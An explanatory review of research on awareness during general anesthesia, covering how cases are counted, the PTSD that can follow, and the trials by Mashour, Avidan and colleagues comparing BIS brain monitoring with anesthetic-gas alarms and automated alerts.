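# Research on awareness during surgery by George Mashour and colleagues at the University of Michigan

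## What is awareness during surgery, and how is it counted?

Intraoperative awareness is a complication of general anesthesia in which a patient becomes conscious during an operation and remembers it afterwards. General anesthesia should leave people unconscious, still and without any memory of the surgery, and nearly always does. When it fails, patients describe hearing the surgeons talk, feeling a tube in the throat or, in the worst cases, feeling the operation. Researchers typically find one or two cases per thousand operations when they interview patients afterwards, but far fewer when they search hospital records. Much of the disagreement about how common awareness is stems from this difference.

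George Mashour, an anesthesiologist and neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, has studied awareness during surgery since the late 2000s, often with Michael Avidan, an anesthesiologist at Washington University in St. Louis. The two worked on large trials that tested whether a brain monitor prevents awareness better than measuring the anesthetic drug does. Michigan's anesthesiology department suited this work because all its operating rooms fed a single electronic record system. Mashour joined the faculty in 2007, founded the university's Center for Consciousness Science in 2014 and chaired the department from 2019 to 2024, according to Michigan Medicine's *George A. Mashour, M.D., Ph.D.* The University of Michigan's *George A Mashour, MD, PhD* page now lists him as vice dean for faculty and as a professor of neuroscience and of anesthesiology.

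Clinicians use "awareness" more narrowly than most people do. *Intraoperative Awareness*, a 2011 review by Mashour, Orser and Avidan, defines it as consciousness with explicit memory of surgical events. Explicit memory is what a person can recall and report. Implicit memory changes behavior without any recollection, as when practice speeds up a reaction. A patient who is conscious during surgery but remembers nothing therefore does not count as a case.

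Many surgical patients could not move or call out if they woke during the operation. Surgeons often need slack muscles, so the anesthesiologist gives a drug that blocks the signal from nerve to muscle. The drug does not affect consciousness, but it stops the muscles of breathing, so the patient needs a ventilator, whose tube passes between the vocal cords and makes speech impossible. *The Incidence of Awareness During Anesthesia* (Sebel, Bowdle and colleagues, 2004) includes descriptions from 25 patients. A 77-year-old woman having eye surgery woke, felt the surgeons working on her eye and heard them talking, but could not move or speak when she tried. A 53-year-old whose arms were tied and eyes were taped shut knew that the operation was under way and tried to think of a way to tell the staff. Sebel and colleagues also noted that high blood pressure and a fast pulse generally do not accompany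 reports of awareness, so ordinary monitors do not reliably reveal it.

### Measuring the drug and measuring the brain

If a patient cannot signal, the anesthesiologist has to infer unconsciousness in another way, such as by measuring how much anesthetic the patient has taken in.

A patient on an inhaled anesthetic breathes some of it back out. The concentration in the last part of each exhaled breath, called the end-tidal anesthetic concentration, is a fair guide to how much drug is reaching the brain, because that gas comes from deep in the lungs, where it is close to balance with the blood. The gases differ in strength, so anesthesiologists compare them using the minimum alveolar concentration, or MAC, which is the concentration at which half of patients do not move in response to a painful surgical stimulus. Mashour, Tremper and Avidan (2009), in *Protocol for the "Michigan Awareness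 Control Study"*, took 1 MAC to be 2% for sevoflurane, 1.2% for isoflurane and 6% for desflurane. For nitrous oxide it is 105%, so nitrous oxide cannot reach 1 MAC by itself at normal pressure. MAC fractions add when gases are combined, so a mixture of 1% sevoflurane and 50% nitrous oxide comes to 0.50 + 0.48, just under 1 MAC.

MAC measures immobility, though, which depends mostly on the spinal cord. Patients lose consciousness at a lower dose. According to the 2011 review by Mashour and colleagues, half of patients become responsive again at roughly 0.3 to 0.5 MAC, a level known as MAC-awake. Memory is even more sensitive to anesthetics. About a quarter of the immobilizing dose of isoflurane was enough to stop volunteers from learning verbal cues.

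As the dose falls from 1 MAC, the typical patient first becomes able to move, then wakes, and starts to form memories only at a still lower dose. Movement is therefore an early warning that the patient may wake. Paralysis is dangerous because it removes that warning without changing the doses at which the patient wakes and forms memories.

All of these figures are also midpoints. At MAC-awake, half of patients respond, and the anesthesiologist can't tell from the number alone whether a particular patient will. Age, body temperature and opioid painkillers change the dose a person needs. Some patients are given total intravenous anesthesia (TIVA), in which the drug, usually propofol, runs in through a vein. There is then no exhaled gas to measure, so no gas alarm will sound if the line leaks into the surrounding tissue.

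The alternative is to record the brain itself. The bispectral index (BIS) is calculated from the electroencephalogram (EEG), the brain's electrical activity at the scalp, which is picked up by a sensor on the forehead. With many common anesthetics, small fast waves give way to large slow ones as anesthesia deepens. The proprietary BIS algorithm combines the strength of the fast beta waves, how closely waves of different frequencies keep in step, and the amount of burst suppression, a pattern of very deep anesthesia in which the trace goes flat between bursts of activity. The result is a single number, from 100 for a fully awake brain to 0 for one with no detectable electrical activity. Users usually aim for 40 to 60.

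In principle this is the better idea, because a patient who needs an unusually large dose will show a normal gas reading, and only a measure of the drug's effect could reveal the problem. But the index has to track consciousness well enough to do this, and the 2011 review lists several reasons to doubt that it does. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, BIS and similar techniques score about 0.75 to 0.9 at telling responsive from unresponsive patients. Across the range of doses that anesthesiologists use, the index hardly changes as the dose rises. Older patients lose responsiveness at higher BIS values than younger ones. Some popular monitors, including BIS, also take between 30 seconds and 2 minutes to register a change, while the risk of later recall rises once a patient has been awake for more than about 30 seconds, so the alarm can come after the memory has formed.

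### Asking the patient

Neither instrument detects awareness in the clinical sense, because neither can tell what a person will remember. For that, somebody has to ask. The standard method is the modified Brice interview, which descends from a questionnaire that Brice and colleagues published in 1970. In the version that the Michigan protocol sets out, the interviewer asks about:

1. the last thing the patient remembers before going to sleep
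2. the first thing the patient remembers on waking
3. any memory from the time in between
4. any dreams during the procedure
5. the worst thing about the operation

The answers to the first two questions show where the gap in the patient's memory begins and ends, which helps reviewers set aside memories of the ride to the operating room or of the recovery ward. Only the third question is directly about memories of the operation.

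If a patient's answer suggests awareness, reviewers who do not know which monitoring the patient had classify the case. They call it definite awareness if someone can confirm the remembered events or if the events very probably happened during surgery, and possible awareness if the patient recalls nothing that clearly happened during surgery.

Under such verdicts, an overheard remark and a long spell of helpless pain each count as one case. To tell them apart, Mashour's group developed the Michigan Awareness Classification Instrument, which sorts reports by what the patient felt and adds the letter D if the patient felt distress, such as fear, suffocation or a sense of impending death. Several of the patients Sebel and colleagues had described a few years earlier would easily fit this classification.

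| Class | What the patient remembers | A patient from Sebel and colleagues who would fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing from the surgery | |
| 1 | Sounds only | Eye surgery, aged 21: a voice saying "careful, careful" |
| 2 | Touch, including the breathing tube | Orthopedic surgery, aged 28: woke and felt the tube |
| 3 | Pain | Orthopedic surgery, aged 46: hip pain that broke into a dream |
| 4 | Being unable to move, speak or breathe | Orthopedic surgery, aged 66: awake in darkness, unable to take a breath; "a terrible experience", so 4D |
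| 5 | Paralysis together with pain | Abdominal surgery, aged 40: felt the wound and could not move or speak; badly frightened, so 5D |

### Why the counts disagree

Sandin and colleagues interviewed patients at two Swedish hospitals and in 2000 reported 19 cases of awareness among 11,785 patients, or 0.16%. Sebel and colleagues later interviewed patients at seven American academic centers and found 25 cases among 19,575, or 0.13%, with another 46 possible cases. They tried to interview everyone twice, in the recovery room and again at least a week later, and found 14 of the 25 cases only in the second interview. A third of the patients never had that interview, so 0.13% is probably too low. Even at that rate, there would be about 26,000 cases a year in the United States. The company that made the BIS monitor paid for the American study and helped with its statistics, and it stood to gain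 if awareness looked common, but the result is close to the Swedish one.

In 2007, Pollard and colleagues used quality-control data from a regional medical center to estimate the rate of awareness at about 1 in 14,000. Critics replied that quality-control data were unsuitable for this purpose and that Pollard's staff had left out the one Brice question directly about recall. The 2011 review also raised the possibility that the center's rate may have been lower because its standard anesthetic protocol worked better.

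Michigan's own records gave a similarly low figure, and a reason to distrust it. *A retrospective study of intraoperative awareness with methodological implications* (2009) found 10 reports of awareness among 44,006 patients who had general anesthesia, or 0.023%. Staff had not asked these patients about awareness, and only noted it if it came up the day after surgery. The same search found 7 reports of unwanted awareness among 22,885 patients who had other kinds of anesthesia, or 0.03%. Since the rate was about as high without general anesthesia as with it, this method can hardly be measuring how often general anesthetics fail.

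The lowest well-known figure comes from Britain's Fifth National Audit Project (NAP5), which reported in 2014 and gathered cases from across the country that patients had brought up themselves. *Inhalation of volatile anesthetics via a laryngeal mask*, a later study of awareness, gives NAP5's headline rate as 1 in 19,000. The audit's own report, from the Royal College of Anaesthetists, acknowledges that studies using the Brice questionnaire consistently find rates of 1 to 2 per 1,000.

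Patients who wake up paralyzed may be more likely to mention it afterward than patients who only hear a few words. According to StatPearls, an online medical reference, the rate in NAP5 was 1 in 8,200 with paralyzing drugs and 1 in 135,900 without them, a sixteenfold difference. In Sandin's interviews, the rates were 0.18% and 0.10%, less than a twofold difference. The smaller difference in the interviews fits this explanation, but the comparison is rough because Sandin had only 19 cases.

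Comparisons between hospitals can't fully rule out that some give better anesthetics. Mashour, Kent and colleagues (2013), in *Assessment of intraoperative awareness with explicit recall*, avoided this problem by applying both methods to one group of patients from the Michigan Awareness Control Study. A single Brice interview 28 to 30 days after surgery found definite awareness in 19 of 18,847 patients, or 0.1%. Routine quality checks on the first day after surgery found 0.02%, or about four people in a group that size. Because the patients and their anesthetics were the same, the fivefold difference must come from the method.

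The fivefold gap may not come from the questions alone, because the interview also took place four weeks later, and Sebel's 14 late cases show that timing matters even when the wording stays the same. A fivefold gap is also too small to explain the whole difference between the interview studies and Pollard or NAP5, so differences in practice may still explain part of it. But the interview figure is the one to use for how many patients wake and remember, and a low number from a hospital that never asked its patients is weak evidence that awareness is rare there.

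### Lasting harm

Some patients take awareness calmly, like the 21-year-old who heard "careful, careful" and said it had not bothered her. But patients generally mind it more than almost any other problem with an anesthetic. The Royal College of Anaesthetists cites a survey in which awareness multiplied the odds of being dissatisfied by 54, compared with about 4 for moderate to severe pain after the operation. The College also identifies distress at the time as an important risk factor for later psychological trouble, which is a good reason for the Michigan scale to mark distress with a D.

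The most studied harm is post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which a person keeps reliving a frightening event, avoids reminders of it and remains on edge. Early estimates of how often it follows awareness were alarming but rested on very few people. After one awareness trial, investigators managed to evaluate seven of the patients who had been aware, and five met the criteria for PTSD.

*Psychological Sequelae of Surgery in a Prospective Cohort of Patients* (2015), a larger follow-up, drew on three awareness trials. It set out to compare 68 patients who had definite or possible awareness with 418 similar patients who had none. A median of two years after surgery, 35 of the first group and 184 of the second filled in a PTSD checklist. Fifteen of the 35 (43%) scored above the screening cutoff, compared with 16% of those without awareness.

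The 43% is the share who passed the checklist's cutoff, which is not the same as the share who developed PTSD. The standard checklist has 17 items, each rated from 1 to 5, which are added up to give the score. *Deployment of personnel to military operations*, a review of soldiers' mental health, explains that this total indicates how severe the symptoms are and is not a clinical diagnosis. A diagnosis requires symptoms of each main kind, but a person can pass the cutoff on sleeplessness and irritability while barely reliving the event. According to the National Center for PTSD's *PTSD Checklist for DSM 5 Instructions*, a clinician using the newer version still has to interview the patient, partly to find out whether the symptoms meet the criteria. Screening tests are deliberately broad so that they miss few real cases.

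When the investigators counted only patients who passed the cutoff and also reported the full range of symptoms, the shares fell to 14% of patients with awareness (5 of 35) and 7.6% of those without. Two fewer cases would have lowered the first figure to 9%. About half of the original 68 patients never completed the checklist. Avoiding reminders is a symptom of PTSD, so the worst affected may be among those missing. Awareness was still linked to PTSD symptoms after the investigators allowed for other risks, including earlier PTSD symptoms and poor social support.

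Laukkala, Ranta and colleagues (2014), in *Long-Term Psychosocial Outcomes after Intraoperative Awareness with Recall*, used a psychiatric diagnostic interview a median of 17 years after the event and found no sign of lasting effects. Mashour and Avidan responded in an editorial with "cautious optimism", as Medical News Today reported. Caution was warranted because the study had only nine patients and nine controls. If 14% of people with awareness still had PTSD, a group of nine would contain about one person with it.

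## Does a brain monitor protect high-risk patients better than a gas alarm?

By 2008, two randomized trials in high-risk patients had produced conflicting results on whether BIS monitoring prevents awareness. Some of these patients were having operations in which a full dose of anesthetic is dangerous, such as major heart surgery, where it can lower blood pressure too far. Others were likely to need more anesthetic than usual, often because they drank heavily or had taken opioids or sedatives for a long time. Up to 1% of such patients may become aware, several times the usual rate, so a trial that enrolls them should have more cases.

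B-Aware, a trial led from Melbourne and published in 2004, compared BIS monitoring with routine care in 2,463 patients. In the BIS group, anesthesiologists adjusted the drugs to keep the index between 40 and 60. In the routine group, they worked as usual with the BIS monitor switched off. Two patients in the BIS group had confirmed awareness, against 11 in the routine group, a reduction of 82%. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects compatible with the data, was 17% to 98%.

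Thirteen cases are too few for a firm conclusion. A third case in the BIS group would have made the difference statistically insignificant. The reviewers also classified another 36 reports as possible awareness, 20 of them from the BIS group. Adding those gives 22 reports with BIS and 27 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Avidan's group at Washington University then ran the B-Unaware trial, published as *Anesthesia awareness and the bispectral index* (2008). It assigned 2,000 high-risk patients either to BIS, with the same target of 40 to 60, or to a protocol based on the anesthetic gas they breathed out, with a target of 0.7 to 1.3 MAC. Alarms sounded in both groups when a reading left its range. This time, each group had two definite cases of awareness.

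### Why the comparison group matters

Awareness was about equally rare in the BIS groups of the two trials, at 0.16% of patients in B-Aware and 0.21% in B-Unaware. The comparison groups differed more, at 0.89% with routine care in B-Aware and 0.21% with gas alarms in B-Unaware. BIS looked effective in B-Aware because it was compared with routine care, which had a much higher rate of awareness.

Dose is one likely reason. Among B-Aware's routine-care patients who had inhaled anesthetics, the median concentration was 0.61 MAC, so more than half averaged below the level that would have set off B-Unaware's gas alarm. Patients in B-Unaware's gas group averaged 0.82 MAC. The gap is large, although the comparison is rough, partly because the B-Aware figure leaves out nitrous oxide, which over a third of its patients also received.

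A higher median dose does not explain why the BIS group in B-Aware did better than the routine group, because the BIS group's median was slightly lower, at 0.57 MAC. If BIS helped, it must have either prompted anesthesiologists to give more drug at the right moments or kept them alert. B-Aware can't separate these explanations. Anesthesiologists in the BIS group had to write down the index every five minutes for the first hour and every ten minutes after that, but those in the routine group did not. Avidan, Palanca and colleagues (2009), in *Protocol for the BAG-RECALL clinical trial*, suggested that this record-keeping could itself have made anesthesiologists more watchful for awareness.

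The monitor's manufacturer, Aspect Medical Systems, thought B-Unaware made an unfair comparison. Its medical director, Scott Kelley, pointed out in *Anesthesia awareness*, an article in the medical-device trade newsletter The Gray Sheet, that anesthesiologists do not routinely use an alarm to keep the gas above a minimum concentration. Alex Evers, one of the B-Unaware investigators, made the opposite complaint about B-Aware, saying in Washington University in St. Louis' *Monitoring device fails to lower risk of anesthesia awareness* that it was "like having a control group that got no treatment."

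Each man was right about a different decision. B-Aware gives a hospital that uses neither alarm some reason to adopt BIS. But a gas alarm costs nothing extra where the equipment already measures exhaled gas, while BIS needs a new disposable sensor for every patient. A hospital deciding whether to buy those sensors needs to know whether BIS works better than the gas alarm, which B-Aware did not test.

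Kelley's criticism of the size of B-Unaware was harder to answer. In a letter with the same title as the trial report, *Anesthesia Awareness and the Bispectral Index*, Kelley, Manberg and Sigl (2008) calculated that the study had an 80% chance of missing a 50% difference between the two methods. The trial's confidence interval supports their general point. It ran from 0.56 percentage points in favor of one method to 0.57 in favor of the other, so BIS could still have been preventing about one case of awareness per 175 patients. Avidan and colleagues acknowledged that a benefit of that size would matter clinically, and planned a trial three times as large.

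### The BAG-RECALL trial

BAG-RECALL randomized 6,041 high-risk patients in St. Louis, Chicago and Winnipeg. Avidan led the trial, and Mashour was the senior author. It enrolled no patients in Michigan, where Mashour was running a companion trial in surgical patients generally.

Patients qualified if they had at least one risk factor on a list that included planned open-heart surgery, severe lung disease, daily drinking, long-term opioid use and a previous episode of awareness. All of them received an inhaled anesthetic without nitrous oxide. This avoided a problem in B-Aware, where more than 40% of patients had total intravenous anesthesia, which a gas alarm can't monitor.

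All the patients wore a BIS sensor on the forehead. In the BIS group, an alarm sounded when the index went above 60 or below 40. Anesthesiologists could still see the gas concentration but had no target for it. In the gas group, the screen hid the BIS number, and an alarm sounded when the gas concentration went below 0.7 or above 1.3 age-adjusted MAC. In both groups, a sign on the anesthesia machine reminded staff to check their reading and consider whether the patient might be aware. As a result, staff vigilance differed less between the two groups than it had in B-Aware.

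The anesthesiologists had to know which alarm they were using, but the patients, interviewers, expert reviewers and statistician did not know who was in which group. Interviewers asked patients the modified Brice questions within 72 hours of surgery and again 30 days after the breathing tube came out. If a patient remembered anything between going to sleep and waking up, a second interviewer asked for details. Three experts then independently classified each report, with a fourth available if two of them held opposing views.

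In *Prevention of intraoperative awareness in a high-risk surgical population*, Avidan, Jacobsohn and colleagues (2011) reported results for the 5,713 patients they managed to interview. In the table, a positive difference means more awareness with BIS.

| Outcome | BIS alarms (2,861 patients) | Gas alarms (2,852 patients) | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
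| Definite awareness | 7 (0.24%) | 2 (0.07%) | 0.17 (−0.03 to 0.38) |
| Definite or possible awareness | 19 (0.66%) | 8 (0.28%) | 0.38 (0.03 to 0.74) |
| Distressing awareness | 8 (0.28%) | 1 (0.04%) | 0.24 (0.04 to 0.45) |

The main outcome was definite awareness. The investigators decided to count distressing cases only after the trial, so that count was post hoc.

The investigators designed the trial expecting awareness in 0.5% of the gas group and hoping that BIS would cut the rate to 0.1%. The actual rate in the gas group was slightly below 0.1%.

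### What a P value of 0.98 means

For definite awareness, the trial's P value was 0.98 despite a result of seven cases against two, because BAG-RECALL used a one-sided test and tested only whether BIS was better. This P value is the probability of getting a result at least as favorable to BIS as the real one if the two alarms are equally good.

A coin-toss calculation comes very close to the formal test. The groups were almost the same size, so if the alarms were equally good, each of the nine definite cases was as likely to fall in one group as in the other. Nine coin tosses can come out in 2⁹ = 512 ways. The only results worse for BIS than the real one are eight cases in the BIS group, which can happen in nine ways, and all nine, which can happen in one. So:

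P(seven or fewer in the BIS group) = 1 − (9 + 1)/512 = 502/512 ≈ 0.98

If the two alarms were equally good, results at least this favorable to BIS would occur 98% of the time, so the trial provides no evidence that BIS is better.

If the two alarms were equally good, the probability of seven *or more* of the nine cases falling in the BIS group would be (36 + 9 + 1)/512, or about 9%. Counting equally lopsided results in both directions raises it to 18%, and researchers conventionally ask for less than 5%. Two equally good alarms would produce a split like this fairly often, so the result does not mean there is a 98% chance that gas alarms are better.

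The other two rows of the table favor gas alarms more strongly. The same two-directional calculation gives about 5% for the 19-to-8 split and 4% for the 8-to-1 split. The 19-to-8 result is borderline and includes many reports that reviewers could not tie to surgery. The 8-to-1 result is post hoc, and investigators who check enough outcomes after a trial will usually find one that differs. Gas alarms may well be better at preventing the worst episodes, but showing that would require a trial designed to test it.

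### How much benefit could BIS still have?

The confidence interval is more useful here than the P value. Its most favorable end for BIS is −0.03 percentage points, or 3 fewer cases of definite awareness per 10,000 patients. If that were the true difference, hospitals would have to use BIS instead of a gas alarm in about 3,333 high-risk patients to prevent one case.

In B-Aware, 138 patients had to be monitored to prevent one case. The B-Aware investigators estimated that preventing one case cost about $2,200, at $16 per use of the monitor. If it took 3,333 patients, the cost would be about $53,000. Avidan and colleagues had said in advance that a benefit smaller than one case prevented per 250 patients would probably be clinically unimportant and not worth the price of the sensors.

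The figure of 3,333 is imprecise. The published interval matches the simplest textbook formula, which is unreliable when there are so few cases. Newcombe's method, which the trial's protocol had specified, is more reliable for rare events. For the same counts it gives an interval of −0.05 to 0.44, or about 2,000 patients per case prevented. With either method, the trial's results make it very unlikely that a brain monitor's benefit over a gas alarm is close to the benefit found in B-Aware.

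BAG-RECALL had no routine-care group, so it can't show how much either alarm helps compared with no alarm. Overall, 0.16% of its patients had definite awareness, the same rate that Sandin's Swedish interviews had found in ordinary surgical patients. Perhaps both alarms prevented most of the awareness that these high-risk patients would otherwise have had, or perhaps the listed risk factors are poor at identifying the patients in danger. The 0.89% rate under routine care in B-Aware favors the first explanation, but B-Aware had a different mix of patients and drugs.

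The investigators also set out several limits before the trial began. The results would not apply to patients given total intravenous anesthesia or to brain monitors other than BIS, and they would not show whether BIS makes awareness more likely when anesthesiologists use it to give as little drug as possible. Some patients might also have an unknown resistance to anesthetics. Randomization normally spreads such traits evenly, but when both the trait and the outcome are rare, a few extra resistant patients in one group could change the result. This is a real concern in a trial with seven cases in one group and two in the other.

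### When neither alarm gives a warning

In five of the nine definite cases in BAG-RECALL, the patient had neither a BIS above 60 nor a gas concentration below 0.7 MAC. Even with both alarms on every patient and a perfect response to each alarm, staff could have prevented at most four of the nine cases.

When an alarm works, the anesthesiologist gives more drug and there is no case to count. The cases that still happen in a trial like this will tend to be the ones that alarms are bad at catching, so five out of nine isn't the share of all episodes that alarms miss.

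Monitoring failed in different ways for the two BIS patients who became aware in B-Aware. One was a 64-year-old man having his throat and airways examined, who felt cold metal in his mouth and tried to shout but could not move. His BIS was between 79 and 82 at the time, well above the target, but B-Aware had not specified alarm limits, and in most cases the alarms were off. The other was a 64-year-old woman who heard the saw cutting through her breastbone at the start of heart surgery. Her BIS was between 55 and 59, inside the target range, so an alarm set at 60 would not have sounded.

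Gas readings can also be misleading. One of the four definite cases of awareness in B-Unaware occurred even though the gas concentration never fell below 0.7 MAC. BIS can help such patients only if it changes noticeably as the anesthetic gets lighter.

Recordings from B-Unaware suggest that BIS, the brain monitor's index, may often barely change when a fall in gas concentration brings a patient closer to waking. Whitlock and colleagues analyzed the recordings in 2011, using the period after the patient is asleep and before the anesthesiologist starts to wake them. BIS changed only slightly as the gas concentration rose or fell, and patients breathing the same concentration had very different BIS values. This also makes BIS a poor guide for adjusting the dose, which fits another result from B-Unaware. Patients in the BIS group received almost exactly as much gas as those in the gas group (0.81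 MAC against 0.82).

Most patients are already deeply unconscious at these concentrations, and a little more gas may not change their brain activity much, so a flat response is not necessarily a fault in the monitor. The concern is the few patients who are close to waking at a normal dose, and neither a standard BIS limit nor a standard gas limit reliably identifies them.

### Patients who have been aware before

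A previous episode may be a better predictor of awareness. Aranake and colleagues reported in 2013 on 241 patients with a history of awareness who had taken part in B-Unaware, BAG-RECALL or the Michigan trial. They compared each one with five similar patients who had no such history. Four of the 241 (1.7%) became aware again, against 4 of the 1,205 others (0.3%). The risk was five times as high, but with only eight cases, the confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 19.9.

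The two groups had received similar anesthetics, so lower doses do not explain the difference. Patients with a history of awareness also showed a different relationship between gas concentration and BIS. Both findings fit the idea that some people are resistant to anesthetics, perhaps for genetic reasons, and are at risk whenever they receive a standard dose. Alternatively, people who have experienced awareness once may be more likely to recognize and report it a second time.

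*Retrospective analysis of cases of intraoperative awareness*, a later series of cases from a large American hospital system, includes a patient who became aware while BIS and vital signs both suggested adequate anesthesia. The paper also describes this as a possible sign of resistance. If so, asking about past awareness before surgery could identify some patients whom both alarms would miss, though it would not help with a first episode. The two groups in Aranake's study were treated similarly, which suggests that anesthesiologists were not yet giving patients with a history of awareness more anesthetic than other patients.

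## Do automatic alerts prevent awareness in surgical patients generally?

The Michigan Awareness Control Study tested alerts in adults having almost any kind of surgery, whatever their risk of awareness. A program searched the electronic records of operations in progress and paged the anesthesia staff when a patient's readings suggested too little anesthetic, whereas BAG-RECALL had used alarms that sounded in the operating room.

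The trial took place at three University of Michigan hospitals. It excluded people with epilepsy, a past brain injury, psychosis or impaired memory, and people having surgery on the forehead, where the BIS sensor goes. For one group, staff could see the BIS number and received a page if it rose above 60. For the other, the number was hidden and staff received a page if the total anesthetic dose fell below 0.5 MAC, adjusted for age. Interviewers who did not know a patient's group asked the modified Brice questions once, about 30 days after surgery.

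Mashour and colleagues planned to enroll 30,000 patients. They assumed that 0.15% of patients would become aware with conventional care and 0.04% with BIS. They needed 14,072 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and the rest allowed for missing data.

Both assumptions were optimistic. The 0.04% came from *Reduction in the incidence of awareness using BIS monitoring* (2004), in which Ekman and colleagues found two cases among 4,945 patients monitored with BIS. They compared this with a rate of 0.18% among 7,826 patients in an earlier study, so any other improvement in care between the two studies would have looked like a benefit of BIS. The 0.15% was a rate for patients without alerts, but Michigan's comparison group would have alerts too. If those alerts prevented awareness, the difference between the groups would be smaller than planned, and even 30,000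 patients might be too few.

### How the program added up the dose

An ordinary gas alarm takes no account of drugs given into a vein, although many patients receive both. The Michigan program combined them into one figure, the effective MAC. Leaving age adjustment aside, the formula is:

effective MAC = sevoflurane/2 + isoflurane/1.2 + desflurane/6 + nitrous oxide/105 + propofol/150

The formula divides the end-tidal percentage of each gas by that gas's MAC. It counts a propofol infusion rate of 150 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute as 1 MAC.

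Suppose a patient is breathing out 0.6% sevoflurane and receiving propofol at 15 micrograms per kilogram per minute. The gas contributes 0.3 and the propofol 0.1. The total of 0.4 is below 0.5, so the program checks whether staff have charted a bolus (a dose given all at once) of a drug such as propofol or etomidate in the last ten minutes. If they haven't, it sends a page that reads "Potentially insufficient anesthesia, please check vaporizers and intravenous lines."

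Suppose the same patient is also receiving dexmedetomidine, a sedative that can halve the amount of gas a person needs. If the infusion rate is at least 0.2 micrograms per kilogram per hour, the program doubles the gas part of the sum. The total becomes 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, and no page goes out.

The propofol term is the weakest part of the formula. The investigators chose 150 based on clinical experience because the hospitals had no way to calculate the drug's concentration in the blood. The same infusion rate can produce quite different concentrations in two patients, or in one patient at different times. The program also relied on the rate that staff had charted, so if the line leaked, the program would still count propofol that the patient was not getting.

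The alerts were also slow. According to the University of Michigan's registry entry for the trial, *Bispectral Index (BIS) Versus Electronic Alerts in the Prevention of Anesthesia Awareness*, the program checked each case every five minutes and sent any page within another 30 to 60 seconds. If a reading crossed the limit just after a check, the page could take nearly six minutes to arrive. The risk of recall rises after about 30 seconds awake, so the alerts would work best for patients whose anesthetic was wearing off but who had not yet woken.

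### Why the trial stopped early

An independent group reviewed the results partway through, as planned, and the trial ended for futility, meaning the results so far made it unlikely that finishing the trial would show less awareness with BIS alerts than with concentration alerts.

Mashour, Shanks and colleagues (2012), in *Prevention of intraoperative awareness with explicit recall in an unselected surgical population*, reported these counts of definite awareness:

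| Alerts based on | Definite awareness | Rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Anesthetic concentration | 11 of 9,376 | 0.12% (0.07% to 0.21%) |
| BIS | 8 of 9,460 | 0.08% (0.04% to 0.16%) |

The P value was 0.48, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

A rough calculation shows why continuing looked pointless. With 14,072 patients per group, the concentration group would have had about 16 cases if its rate had held steady. The BIS group already had eight, so even if no more of its patients had become aware, the final difference of 16 to 8 would have missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

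But stopping for futility does not show that the two alerts are equally good. The simplest textbook formula gives a confidence interval for the difference that runs from 0.12 percentage points in favor of BIS to 0.06 points in favor of concentration alerts. The investigators designed the trial to detect a difference of 0.11 points, and the interval still just includes a difference that large in favor of BIS. The comparison also leaves out about 15% of the 22,185 patients listed in the registry entry. With only 19 cases in total, a few more among the missing patients could have changed the result.

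If the observed difference were real, hospitals would have to use BIS alerts instead of concentration alerts in about 3,000 patients to prevent one case. At the B-Aware investigators' estimate of $16 per use, that would cost nearly $50,000. But other trials give no reason to think the difference is real. The Michigan trial, B-Unaware and BAG-RECALL together had 17 definite cases with BIS and 15 with alerts based on dose, among about 26,500 patients.

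BIS alerts did not help patients recover faster, either. The two Michigan groups took a similar time to be ready to leave the recovery room and had similar rates of nausea or vomiting. *Effectiveness Assessment of Bispectral Index Monitoring Compared with Conventional Monitoring*, a 2024 meta-analysis, also found no clear effect of BIS on nausea.

Recovery may depend on how anesthesiologists use the monitor. Kumar, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Bispectral index-guided versus standard anaesthesia monitoring for intraoperative awareness prevention*, randomized 200 patients in India. Anesthesiologists in the BIS group adjusted sevoflurane to keep the index between 40 and 60, and their patients received 24% less of it and left recovery about 11 minutes sooner. Michigan's alerts warned only of too little anesthetic, so there was little reason to expect them to reduce the dose. No patient in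 the Indian trial had definite awareness, but at the usual rates even one case would be unlikely among 200 patients.

### Did either kind of alert help?

Both groups in the Michigan trial were supposed to have alerts, so the randomized comparison can't show whether alerts are better than none. But because of technical problems, 3,384 patients assigned to BIS had no BIS readings in the record, so the program had nothing to base an alert on. The investigators treated these patients as a group that had received no intervention, which provided a partial substitute for a randomized group without alerts.

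Thirteen of the 3,384 (0.38%) had definite or possible awareness, compared with 5 of the 6,076 (0.08%) whose BIS readings did reach the record. This is a 4.7-fold difference (confidence interval 1.7 to 13.1).

Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but the missing readings may not have been random. Equipment could have failed more often in certain operating rooms, in long operations or when patients lay in awkward positions, and any of these might be associated with a different risk of awareness. The comparison was also post hoc and included possible cases of awareness.

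The 0.38% is more believable because the American interview study of 2004, in which patients had no special alerts, had a similar rate of 0.36% for definite and possible cases combined. For definite cases alone, Michigan's overall rate was 0.10%, compared with 0.13% in the American study, so if the alerts prevented any definite cases, they did not prevent many. However, the American investigators interviewed most patients twice, and might have found fewer cases with a single interview, as in Michigan.

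The missing readings also make the trial's main result harder to interpret. More than a third of the patients counted in the BIS group could not have received a BIS alert, so if BIS alerts work, the trial would have understated their benefit. Excluding those patients would not solve the problem, because the comparison with the concentration group would no longer be randomized.

*Bispectral Index versus Minimum Alveolar Concentration for Prevention of Intraoperative Awareness* (Memtsoudis and Liu, 2012), an editorial published with the trial, discussed the investigators' suggestion that the automated alert may matter more than the measurement behind it. A page can alert a distracted clinician to an empty vaporizer (the device that adds anesthetic to the gas) whichever measurement triggers it. This would explain why BIS and concentration alerts performed about equally well, but the results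 would also be similar if neither alert had much effect. The editorial went too far in concluding that both kinds of alert reduce awareness compared with no intervention. The trial's abstract reports such a reduction only for BIS, and only from the accidental comparison.

### Is there a right level for an alert?

The editorial also warned of alarm fatigue, in which staff stop responding because so many alarms turn out not to matter. The Michigan program made some allowance for this by letting clinicians suspend the alerts for 30 minutes after at least two pages if they entered a reason, such as that they were already waking the patient.

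An ideal limit would catch most patients who are about to become aware without setting off many false alarms. Shanks, Mashour and colleagues looked for one in a secondary analysis of the Michigan data, published in 2015. They scored how well each reading separated patients who became aware from those who did not, where 0.5 is again no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Anesthetic concentration scored 0.43 and BIS 0.49, and they could not identify a useful limit for either.

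Dose may still matter despite these scores. There were few cases to analyze, and the alerts themselves could have weakened the link by prompting anesthesiologists to give more drug in time. Even so, the analysis does not suggest that a better limit would have made either method effective.

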